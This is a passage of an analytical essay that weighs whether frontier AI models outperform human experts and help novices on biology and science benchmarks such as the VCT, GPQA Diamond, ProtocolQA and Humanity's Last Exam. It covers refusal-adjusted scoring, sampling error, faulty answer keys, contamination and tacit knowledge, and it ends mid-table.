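OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions that could help with dangerous work, and Astra declines more of them than earlier models did. Because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, OpenAI also publishes an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct. Astra's upper bounds are 63.1% on the VCT, 45.4% on ProtocolQA, 90.0% on the Gryphon test and 63.5% on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI attributes most of the apparent large gains over earlier models on some of these tests to the extra refusals.

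On the Gryphon test, whether Astra outscores the experts depends on how refusals are counted. Astra's 63.3% is 38 right answers out of 60, and its upper bound of 90% is 54, so it refused about 16 questions and got six wrong. It is well below the experts' consensus score of 80% if refusals count as wrong, but above it if they are left out, with 38 right answers out of 44, or 86%. On the other three tests, the conclusion is the same either way. Leaving refusals out gives Astra about 60% on the VCT, 57% on TroubleshootingBench and 43% on ProtocolQA.

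When SecureBio ran the VCT itself, excluding refusals, Astra scored 57.8%. This is close to the 60% implied by OpenAI's figures, even though SecureBio tested a pre-release version. Astra also scored 57.7% on a second version of the test, VCT-v2. Both scores were the highest SecureBio had seen. On the HPCT, Astra only matched the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On World Class Biology, a set of short-answer research problems, it scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

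OpenAI is considering retiring both the Gryphon test and TroubleshootingBench because it suspects they are close to saturation. That makes sense for the Gryphon test, where Astra rarely answers wrongly, but it is surprising for TroubleshootingBench, where the best model still misses at least a third of the questions even on the most generous count. If TroubleshootingBench is nearly saturated, better models would also miss many of the remaining questions, perhaps because the official answer is wrong or several answers are defensible. The gap between 48% and 100% would then be a poor measure of how much laboratory knowledge models still lack.

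### A harder version of ProtocolQA

*LABBench2* (2026) includes ProtocolQA2, a successor to FutureHouse's original test. ProtocolQA2 keeps the planted errors but puts them into longer and more complicated protocols. For some questions, the candidate must find the error in the protocol as published, for example in a PDF.

*Operon-S1* (2026), a paper by the developers of an AI agent, reports the agent's results on half of this new test. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. This one has to name the step that caused the failure and the change that would fix it. Across about 17 runs on each of 62 questions, it got 780 of 1,060 answers right, or 74%. A version with instructions tailored to protocol troubleshooting answered 51 of the 62 correctly, against 47 for the standard version, a difference small enough to be chance.

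These figures compare versions of an agent and include no expert score. Still, 74% is surprisingly good on a test meant to be harder than the one on which Astra scored 41%. The developers were using these questions to improve their agent, which may have raised its scores, and they may also mark answers more leniently than OpenAI does. Either way, Astra's result on the older test is weak evidence that models are generally poor at finding mistakes in protocols.

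Fourteen of the 62 questions accounted for 191 of the agent's 280 wrong answers. The agent was wrong about 80% of the time on those fourteen and about 11% of the time on the rest. Its developers attributed the errors to the agent misdiagnosing the cause of the failure. A scientist with one of those fourteen problems would gain little by asking the agent again, because it would usually make the same mistake.

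Planted errors may also be a poor guide to how protocols go wrong in real laboratories. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of changes to real protocols, criticizes ProtocolQA2 because the changes that experts find plausible when writing questions may differ from those that occur in actual work. TroubleshootingBench reduces this problem by starting from procedures that scientists have used themselves, but the scientists still had to invent the errors. People troubleshooting a real experiment also don't know in advance that there is exactly one mistake, or that it is in the written instructions.

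## Are the comparisons with human experts fair?

The comparisons are mostly fair. Some test conditions help the models and others help the people, and most of these effects can be roughly estimated. The leads that models have held since 2025 on GPQA Diamond and the VCT are larger than almost any one of these effects. OpenAI's first claim, from September 2024, is less secure. The VCT result also depends more than one might expect on a rule that the virologists had to work alone.

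### How the experts took the tests

The VCT favored the human experts by giving each virologist questions from their own sub-area. The human score usually cited for GPQA Diamond, about 70%, is much harder to interpret. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, which documents a free version of the test that runs on AISI's software, lists the score for PhD-level experts as 65% in one place and 69.7% in another. It credits the 69.7% to the paper that introduced GPQA, but the figure comes from OpenAI's 2024 comparison. There is also no clear account of how well the experts' specialties matched the questions.

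AISI's specialists may have been weaker than the word suggests, since an "equivalent professional" could come from biosecurity policy. That would favour the models, but probably not by enough to matter. If half of the biology specialists were policy people who scored only 20%, the other half would have averaged 56% to give the overall score of 38%. That is still below the best model's score of about 61%.

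The time limit on the VCT, 15 to 30 minutes a question, also favours the models. A virologist with a real problem would spend an afternoon on it. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 90 minutes for each question on the same test, and across their benchmarks the novices without a model barely improved with more time. Experts would presumably make better use of the extra hour, so this is only weak evidence that the limit did little to lower their scores.

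Pay probably matters too, though its effect is hard to measure. Most of the novices who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to double-check their work. If experts work under similar terms, their scores understate what they could do with a stronger incentive.

The virologists had an advantage because they could search the internet, while the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had to answer from a single prompt. That advantage is probably modest on questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. On GPQA, free browsing did little to help people answer questions outside their field.

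Finally, testers must choose which human score to report. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the mean or the same measure used for the model, and ask developers to justify any other choice. They also ask developers with no human baseline to explain why one wasn't feasible and to give another reference point for interpreting the score. Most of the comparisons so far don't report everything this standard asks for.

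A strong expert scores about 9 points higher than a typical one on the VCT, which doesn't change the result. On ProtocolQA the gap is 12 points, and GPT-6 Astra roughly ties the typical expert but loses to the strong one.

Comparing a model with the single best expert would be even harsher, and partly unfair to the model, because luck contributes to the top score in any group. For example, if 36 equally good virologists each answered 20 questions, with a 22% chance of getting any question right, the luckiest would score around 40%, almost double their true ability. So it doesn't count much against o3 that a couple of virologists beat it.

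### All-or-nothing scoring

The VCT's strict scoring exaggerates differences between candidates.

If a candidate has the same chance *p* of judging each of a question's seven statements correctly, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁷. Judging 80% of statements correctly gives a score of 21%, and judging 89% correctly gives 44%. Those are almost exactly the scores of the average virologist and o3. The model could therefore score twice as high as the average virologist with an accuracy only nine percentage points higher on each statement.

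The ratio between scores also depends on the number of statements in a question, which ranges from four to ten. With four statements, the same two candidates would score 41% and 63%, so the better one would score about 1.5 times as high, while with ten they would score 11% and 31%, a ratio of almost three. Test writers can therefore widen the ratio by adding statements, even if the candidates' knowledge of virology stays the same.

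A candidate's answers to the statements in one question tend not to be independent. A virologist who has used a technique for years will probably get all seven statements right, while one who has never used it may get three or four wrong. In the extreme case, a candidate either understands the whole question or guesses at random on every statement. To score 22% on seven-statement questions, that candidate must understand about 21% of the questions, and so gets about 61% of individual statements right. To score 44%, the candidate must get about 72% of statements right. The gap is then 11 points per statement, close to the nine points under independence, and the true gap is probably around ten.

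Partial credit offers a more direct check. For each answer on the VCT and two similar tests, the HPCT and the MBCT, Zhang and colleagues counted how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. If the correct set is A, C and F and someone chose A, C and D, the distance is two. On all three tests, at every point the researchers checked, novices with a model were closer to the correct answers than novices without one, so strict marking didn't create the advantage of having a model. But this comparison included only novices, so it doesn't show how far o3 was ahead of virologists under partial credit.

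Judged per statement, o3 still has a real lead of nine points. The average virologist makes about 20 mistakes per 100 statements and o3 makes 11. "Twice as good as virologists" is a bad description of that lead, and it would be more accurate to say that o3 makes a bit more than half as many mistakes.

Strict scoring also means that the ban on asking colleagues greatly lowers the experts' scores. Suppose three virologists each judge 80% of statements correctly, make their mistakes independently and settle each statement by majority vote. The panel will judge about 90% of statements correctly, and so will answer about 46% of seven-statement questions correctly, slightly more than o3 did. A panel of five would get 66%, more than GPT-6 Astra's 56%.

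Real panels would do worse than this because virologists share training and textbooks, and therefore some of their mistakes. Still, on the Gryphon tacit-knowledge test, the experts' pooled answers scored 17 points higher than a strong individual. It seems quite likely that a few virologists discussing each question would have matched o3 in April 2025, but it is unclear whether they would match the best models of 2026. The comparisons still support the claim that the models beat one virologist working alone, though not that they beat a virology laboratory. The narrower claim is useful because many people who need a virologist don't have even one.

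### Sampling error

Diamond's 198 questions are a small sample of graduate science, and a candidate might have scored higher or lower on a different 198. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary by chance. For a score *s* on *n* questions it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), or 3.3 points for a score of 70% on Diamond. Inspect Evals reports a similar standard error, 3.4 points, for a model that scored 65.2%. A score of 70% is compatible with a true level of roughly 63% to 77%.

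In September 2024, o1 scored 77.3%, 7.6 points above the experts' 69.7%. Both scores are uncertain, and the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the lead is 1.7 standard errors, just short of the two that researchers usually require to call a difference statistically significant. Vals AI ran its own test of o1 and got 73.2%, which reduces the lead to less than one standard error.

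The table shows the same calculation for other comparisons. The calculation assumes that each human score is based on one answer per question, which is only roughly true.

| Comparison | Questions | Model's lead in points | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and PhD experts, GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra and PhD experts, GPQA Diamond | 198 | 26.6 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
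| o3 and the average virologist, VCT | 322 | 21.7 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Best 2025 model and specialists, AISI's biology set | about 280 | 23 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra and the 80th-percentile scientist, TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra and the 80th-percentile scientist, ProtocolQA | 108 | −12.6 | 6.7 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra and the 80th-percentile expert, Gryphon test | 60 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

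These figures slightly understate how well both the models and the people perform, because both answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions would lower both scores but affect the difference between them less.

In September 2024, o1 outscored the experts OpenAI had recruited on the 198 Diamond questions. The 2024 data suggest it would probably also outscore PhD scientists on new questions of the same kind, but they don't establish this. The models' lead became clear the following spring. o3, released in April 2025, scored 84.1% in Vals AI's test, about three and a half standard errors above the experts.

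Sampling error could not account for the VCT result or AISI's biology result. The two smaller differences between models and scientists in the table, on TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA, could each shrink considerably if someone repeated the test with new questions and new scientists. Each of those human baselines comes from fewer than 20 people.

### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes the model is right and the answer key is wrong, but this seems to be uncommon on GPQA Diamond. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions for testing whether people and models can spot errors, had experts review all 198 questions. It marked seven as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original checkers had also doubted the answer. That is 3.5% of the test, close to the 3.6% (6 of 165 questions) that the statistical audit flagged.

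If those seven keys are wrong, a model that knows everything will be marked right on about 191 questions, or 96.5%. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The best models probably already answer nearly all the correctly keyed questions, although a model can also match a wrong key by luck.

Faulty answer keys hardly affect the comparison with human experts on Diamond. The experts lose points on the bad questions too. Even if models lost points on all seven of those questions and the experts lost none, correcting the keys would widen the models' lead by only 3.5 points.

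The problem is much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, which many developers turned to when GPQA became too easy. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). About 41% of the questions are in mathematics, and about 27% are in biology, medicine, chemistry and physics combined. A $500,000 prize fund attracted good questions, but a question was eligible only if the leading models of the time failed it.

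That filter lets through questions with wrong answers attached, because a model that solves one correctly is marked as failing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. If 4% of the attempts had wrong answers attached, that would be 2,800 questions. Nearly all of them would pass, and they would make up more than a fifth of the 13,000. Human reviewers then had to catch them, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes.

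FutureHouse examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and reported that 29% had answers that conflicted with published evidence. Phan and colleagues reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. They estimate 15.4% for the whole exam. Disagreement doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the exam's answer, and some questions draw on contributors' unpublished experiments, which reviewers can't look up. When Phan and colleagues counted a question as disputed if a single reviewer objected, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how many objections are needed to count a question as disputed.

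The physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

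The largest clean-up so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that mostly works for Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. The team passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain. The 27% that passed unchanged understates how much of the exam is sound, because the team passed a question only if experts found no problem with it or its answer, and revised some questions because of faults in the worked solution or the notation.

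Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the cleaned-up version. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, then those questions make up about a quarter of the exam, since a quarter of 30 to 40 points is 7.5 to 10. This estimate is rough, and Zhai and colleagues used models to help find the errors, which could bias the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. But the estimate is in the same range as those from the other audits.

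Scores on the exam have still risen quickly. When it was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. A few months earlier, o1 had beaten the PhD experts on Diamond. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that the organisers published in *Nature*, reports 25.3% for GPT-5. By September 2026 the best score in OpenAI's comparison table was 65%. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model misses all of those questions, it is getting 77% of the remaining questions right. If 25% are wrong, it is getting 87%.

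Humanity's Last Exam can't show whether models beat experts, because it has no expert baseline. Phan and colleagues describe low scores as a sign of the gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they infer that frontier from the question writers, who each knew the answers to their own questions. No individual would do well on an exam that covers over a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and biblical Hebrew. A proper baseline would need specialists in each subject to answer questions that somebody else wrote. Errors in the answer key would then lower the specialists' scores too. Until someone collects that baseline, the exam can be used to compare models with each other, with some care about small differences, but not with experts.

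### Leaked questions and self-reported scores

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. This is a serious worry because it would give the model an advantage that no expert has. For this reason, the *Nature* paper lists models released after the exam separately. A few of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues also came across questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

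A model that could answer 70% of the Diamond questions without having seen them would need to have memorised about 87% of the remaining answers to score 96%. That much leakage isn't impossible for a test that has been online since 2023, but such a model would score only about 70% on new questions of the same difficulty.

The usual defence against leaked questions is to keep some private. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set so that testers can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 public benchmarks with 8 private ones and found no meaningful difference in how saturated they were. If leaks were the main reason for high scores, the public benchmarks should have saturated first. But eight private benchmarks is a small sample, and the study measured how closely the top models'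 scores cluster, which is only indirectly related to memorisation.

Leakage may have raised the scores on Diamond somewhat, but models would still have outscored PhD scientists without it. Models also beat experts on questions they are unlikely to have seen, such as AISI's private sets, and GPT-6 Astra did equally well on both versions of the VCT. No private test with a human baseline supports the scores on Humanity's Last Exam in this way.

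Developers can also inflate their models' scores by choosing how to run a test. For example, they can take the most common answer from many attempts and report the result as an ordinary score. Epoch AI checked developers' GPQA scores and found no significant inflation and no evidence of this practice.

Independent tests can be misleading in the opposite direction, and by much more. In December 2025 Inspect Evals listed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on Diamond, below the human experts and about 19 points below what Epoch had measured for the older GPT-5. GPT-5.1 finished all 198 questions in two minutes and six seconds, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes on 197 of them and scored 92.9%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.1 ran on a setting that gave it almost no time to reason. Anyone relying on its score would have concluded that OpenAI's models had fallen behind the scientists again.

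## Do the answers show recall, reasoning or practical know-how?

The scores reflect recall, reasoning and the kind of practical know-how that people could write down but mostly haven't. They are not evidence of manual skill. It is still hard to say how much of a given score comes from recall and how much from reasoning. Many of the experiments that try to separate the two used models from 2025 or earlier, and some of the most striking results have simpler explanations than those the researchers favour.

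### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills like cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but can't say how she does it, and she may even have a completely wrong theory about it. The publisher's page for his book *The Tacit Dimension* (Chicago Reference) quotes the better-known version of the claim, "we can know more than we can tell".

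Polanyi explained this through attention. Someone doing skilled work relies on many small details while attending to something else. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses. People can't easily report the details they rely on in this way, and they perform worse when they attend to them.

Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill even though they can't put all of it into words. In his view, a lesson works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher wasn't able to say. Researchers can film a skilled worker and name each movement, but the learner still has to find the knack of putting the movements together.

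Polanyi thought that the lists of symptoms a medical student learns from a textbook are useless until the student has learned to apply them at the bedside. If he was right, reading alone should not be enough to make a good troubleshooter either. On his view, it is therefore surprising that models trained largely on text outscore virologists on questions about failed experiments.

*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, could make this less surprising. Collins thinks people, including himself in his earlier work, had been using "tacit knowledge" to mean three different things.

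**Relational tacit knowledge** could be written down but hasn't been. Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the other person needs it. For example, a technician might not mention that the left-hand incubator runs cold, because everyone in the laboratory already knows. Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and came to think that much of what they had to learn from one another was of this kind.

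**Somatic tacit knowledge** is held in the body. The publisher's summary of Collins's book at Chicago Reference gives balancing on a bicycle as an example. Pressing a wire loop on the jelly just hard enough is another. Collins thinks scientists could in principle describe this knowledge completely, though the description presumably wouldn't give anyone the skill.

**Collective tacit knowledge** is located in society and not in any one person, according to *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's (2013) review of the book. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. In a microbiology laboratory, the equivalent might be knowing how clean a dish has to look before a careful colleague would use the colonies on it. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit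 by small steps from what people understand now, although he doesn't rule out that some genius will manage it.

The three usually occur together and feel the same to people learning them. He thinks this is probably why nobody had separated them before.

### Testing tacit knowledge in writing

The VCT is partly a test of tacit knowledge. This seems contradictory, because someone has to write down the right answer to grade a question, and writing it down makes it explicit.

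Collins's division mostly removes the contradiction. In his account, the same piece of knowledge can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another. When the technician writes "the left-hand incubator runs cold", some relational knowledge becomes explicit and nothing is lost. A written test can measure whether a candidate has this kind of knowledge, even if people had rarely written it down before the question existed.

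A model trained on text can answer some questions whose answers seem never to have been written down. The answer might be in a doctoral thesis, an equipment manual or an old forum post that the question's writer never saw. The model might also have worked it out from other written material, or the list of options might have given it away. A right answer doesn't show which of these happened, but someone who only wants good advice has little reason to care whether the model recalled the cause or worked it out.

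A written test may also pick up signs of collective knowledge. In his first description of the laser builders, Collins compared their experience to learning a language rather than gathering separate pieces of information. A language model has learned from a vast number of examples how scientists write about their work, and it may have picked up some of their standards. If a question depends on what a competent laboratory would consider good enough, and the answer key reflects the experts' shared view, a model that consistently answers such questions correctly has at least learned what the community tends to say. Collins would resist calling this knowledge, because machines don't share people's social life. The model has also learned the standards from written accounts, which may lag behind what scientists now do.

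A written test can't measure somatic knowledge, the physical skill of carrying out a procedure. Someone could answer every question about the wire loop correctly without being able to use one, and a skilled technician might be unable to explain what she does.

Questions with images can test some practical know-how. Recognising a contaminated dish from a photograph is the kind of skill that Polanyi considered tacit, and AISI found in 2025 that models had become better than experts at image-based troubleshooting. But these questions don't test whether a model would notice a problem without being prompted.

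Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the VCT and LAB-Bench in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports a laboratory trial with novices. They say the tests don't capture hands-on skill or somatic tacit knowledge. Their trial also showed that it is easy to overestimate how much of a task is tacit. They had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge a cell's health from a mentor. Far more novices succeeded than the researchers had expected, even without a model. Participants with and without models named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so perhaps novices could learn much of what a mentor would have taught them by watching someone else do the work.

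### The case for recall

One argument for recall is that the models were trained on much of the relevant literature, and most exam questions have an answer that follows from something already published. "Google-proof" only means that certain people failed to find the answer in the time they had. Someone outside chemistry may not know what to search for when given a chemistry question, but a model doesn't have to search for what it learned in training.

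The models may also have been trained on the questions themselves. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans? (2026)* found that questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school to professional level, are widely available online.

Remembering facts is different from remembering test questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses "memorization" only for reproducing text almost exactly, an ability that usually fails if the wording changes by more than a little. It warns against treating every correct recall as memorization. A virologist who remembers reading about the cause of a failed experiment is using her expertise, and the same recall is useful in a model. The more damaging claim is that models match familiar questions to familiar answers and would fail if a problem were slightly different, as real laboratory problems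 nearly always are.

The best evidence for that claim comes from altering the answer options. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct one. A candidate who knows the original answer should notice that it is missing and choose the new option, while one who is only looking for the most familiar-sounding option will choose a wrong one.

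They ran this on MMLU and on university entrance questions that had never been public. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models on the English versions.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Private exam, original | Private exam, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning model) | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
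| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

After the change, the models lost on average 57% of their score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. A model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original score would have dropped from a strong mark to a failing one.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to medical exam questions and had a clinician check that the new option was correct. On the 68 questions that remained, DeepSeek-R1's right answers fell from 63 to 57, o3-mini's from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 55 to 29. They concluded that the models were more brittle than their scores suggested.

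These drops are large, but I don't think they show mainly that the models had memorised the questions.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues treat the smaller drop on the private exam as a sign that models had seen the public questions. But the drop on the private exam was still 50%, only seven points smaller than on the public questions. Exposure to the exact questions would cause little or no drop on the private exam, so something else must explain most of the effect.

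Part of the drop is probably due to models avoiding the new option. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% of the altered MMLU questions right, when random guessing would have got about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests the model was avoiding "none of the others" rather than guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that exam writers seldom make that option the right answer. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways (2025)* found the same weakness in school arithmetic, where models can calculate the answer. With five options, GPT-3.5 got 85% of the problems right when the answer was one of the listed numbers, 32% when it was "none of the above" and 17% when it was "something else". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the drop depends partly on the wording.

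Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on the altered questions, so it is also unclear how much worse people would do. Many doctors would probably lose a few points too.

Still, the reasoning models' scores fell least in both studies, possibly because these models work out an answer before looking at the options. The problem also matters less for open-ended tests. AISI's troubleshooting questions, for example, have no answer options, and models outscored the specialists on those too.

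Rewording questions has a smaller effect than removing the right option. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of what a capability is, tested this on GPQA with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which both got 47% of the original questions right. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rephrase the questions and checked that no relevant information was lost. The models were somewhat sensitive to the rewording, an effect the researchers called "non-negligible". If the models had only memorised GPQA's text, rephrasing should have lowered their scores much more.

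### The case for more than recall

The outsiders who tried GPQA could search the whole web and still did badly, so access to the text isn't enough. Answering also requires seeing which part of the text applies to the question and what follows from it, and models now do this far better than those outsiders did.

A model can't have memorised private questions, but it may have memorised the facts needed to answer them. Private questions therefore strengthen the case that a model reasons, but can't prove it on their own. Questions with images are better evidence in one respect, because a model can't have read a description of a dish that a virologist photographed in her own laboratory for the test.

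Thinking for longer can help a model remember facts, so gains from longer reasoning aren't clear evidence of more than recall. OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o mostly in physics and chemistry and hardly at all in biology. That is what one would expect if the extra thinking helped with calculations but not with facts, but better recall could also explain some of the gain.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on short factual questions that they had to answer from memory. Reasoning helped the models retrieve facts they already had, even though the questions gave them little to work out. So a higher score with more thinking doesn't by itself show better inference. If thinking had mainly helped o1 remember, its biology score should have improved too. It barely improved, but this is weak evidence because there were only 19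 biology questions.

In *IsoSci*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately by building 144 pairs of problems that need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, the first problem asks for the pressure of a gas and the second for the acidity of a solution. Both require remembering a formula, putting in the numbers and calculating. The researchers compared models that reason at length with models that don't, including two models tested with reasoning on and off.

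The researchers argued that reasoning should help with both problems in a pair if it makes a model better at following the steps, but with only one if it helps the model find a missing fact. Across five comparisons, reasoning corrected a wrong answer in 69 pairs, and in 63 of those (91%) it did so for only one problem. They concluded that on short science problems, reasoning works mainly as extended retrieval.

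I think this overstates what the experiment found. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3-32B corrected 21 answers and made 20 correct ones wrong. In Gemini 2.0 Flash it corrected 8 and made 9 wrong. Those gains look a lot like chance, and chance would rarely improve the answers to both problems in a pair. A corrected arithmetic slip would also count as a gain in knowledge, because the other problem had no slip to correct. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their 91% is an upper bound.

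A technical problem affects some of the other scores. About 23% of requests to the models returned no usable answer, partly because of a length limit of 8,192 tokens (roughly, word fragments). This probably explains why o3-mini, which beat GPT-4o mini by 19 points on GPQA Diamond, lost to it by 25 points on these easier problems. In the same study, o3-mini scored only 60% on MMLU's science questions, while Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured 89% on MMLU as a whole. On *MediQAl*, a set of French medical exam questions, some open reasoning models also reached 8,192 tokens before they finished reasoning, and so never gave an answer.

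*MediQAl* also sorts its questions into those that need understanding and those that need reasoning. OpenAI's o3 got 75% of the understanding questions right and 71% of the reasoning questions. If the labels are accurate, a model that could only recall facts should have shown a much larger gap.

A training experiment gives clearer evidence of a general skill. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave an existing Qwen model extra training on worked solutions, then tested it on science problems. Training on science and technology solutions raised its score from 37.1 to 40.5, training on mathematics solutions alone raised it to 42.0, and training on both raised it to 42.8. Mathematics alone also helped more on a harder set of problems, raising the score from 14.0 to 18.2, compared with 16.1 for science and technology. A Llama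 model showed the same pattern.

Mathematics solutions contain hardly any chemistry or biology, so the model can't have improved by learning new facts about those subjects. It must have become better at using what it already knew. Some of the improvement may be better retrieval, as in *Thinking to Recall*, but bringing the right fact to a new problem and using it correctly is a good part of what people mean by reasoning.

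### Questions that nobody had answered in print

Asking about unpublished results is the cleanest way to rule out recall. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) had AI agents predict the outcomes of laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. It used 100 tasks from recent studies in the Nature group of journals and 16 from unpublished experiments. Twelve of the 13 agent set-ups ranked the unpublished outcomes significantly better than chance. The agents can't have remembered those results, so they must have inferred something about them from general knowledge.

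The agents' predictions weren't very accurate, however. On the public tasks, the best agent's predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.478 with the real one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. An agent with that correlation would pick the higher of two results about two times out of three. The agents also agreed with one another more than with the measurements, which suggests that they share wrong assumptions. Asking a second model would therefore help less than asking a second, independent scientist.

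*SciPredict* (2026) has 405 tasks based on recent experiments in 33 specialised areas of physics, biology and chemistry. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts got about 20%. Some models beat the experts, but all scores were low. The models' accuracy was about 20% at every confidence level, so their confidence did not help identify correct answers.

These results suggest that models lose much of their advantage over specialists when existing writing doesn't imply the answer. They don't show that models are bad at troubleshooting, because predicting an experiment's result is harder than explaining an experiment that has already failed, where the failure is a clue.

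### What a high troubleshooting score implies

If someone has a problem with a common laboratory procedure and describes it as fully as a test question would, the scores justify expecting a leading model to identify the cause at least as often as a specialist working alone. This holds whether the model remembers the cause or works it out.

The inference is weaker for a new procedure, because the model may have nothing to recall and have to rely on the kind of prediction that *SciPredict* found to be unreliable. If the models' confidence is as uninformative in troubleshooting as it was in *SciPredict*, the user also can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one by how certain it sounds. An experienced microbiologist would often notice that a suggestion made no sense, but a beginner might spend a week on it.

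Someone working in the lab may also leave out an important detail, and a good adviser would ask about it. Most of these tests give the model a fixed description and mark its first answer, so the scores don't measure how well it would ask for missing details.

Polanyi described a gap between an instruction and the act of carrying it out, and even a perfect diagnosis leaves that gap. A model can tell a student to let the loop cool and spread the cells gently, but she has to learn for herself how gently to spread them, and she may ruin several dishes first.

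A model's instructions sometimes don't fit the equipment. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a blog post about a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an early version of the set-up in which novices could show ChatGPT their work on video. The model kept telling them to press a red button on a machine that had no red button. The researchers had less trouble after they switched to o1 with a research tool, but a model could make that mistake at the bench and still get full marks on a written test.

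## Do novices perform better with a model's help, on paper and in the laboratory?

Novices answer written biology questions much better when they can use a frontier model. The one large laboratory trial so far points to a small benefit, which could be due to chance. It used models from the summer of 2025. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026, so it is unclear how much today's models would help.

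### Written questions

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them tasks from eight sets. Six were question sets, including the VCT, the HPCT, the MBCT and Humanity's Last Exam. The other two contained long tasks for people who could program, and participants had up to 13 hours for some of these. Participants worked either with web search alone or with a choice of leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

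Ten of the participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered the question sets over two months, each alternating between working with and without models, so the same people can be compared under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most did a single long task, either with models or without.

With models, novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. Their odds of a right answer were 4.16 times higher (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues also describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that number is a ratio of odds.

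The table compares assisted novices with experts and with models that had no human help. The o3 score comes from the VCT's developers.

| Test | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
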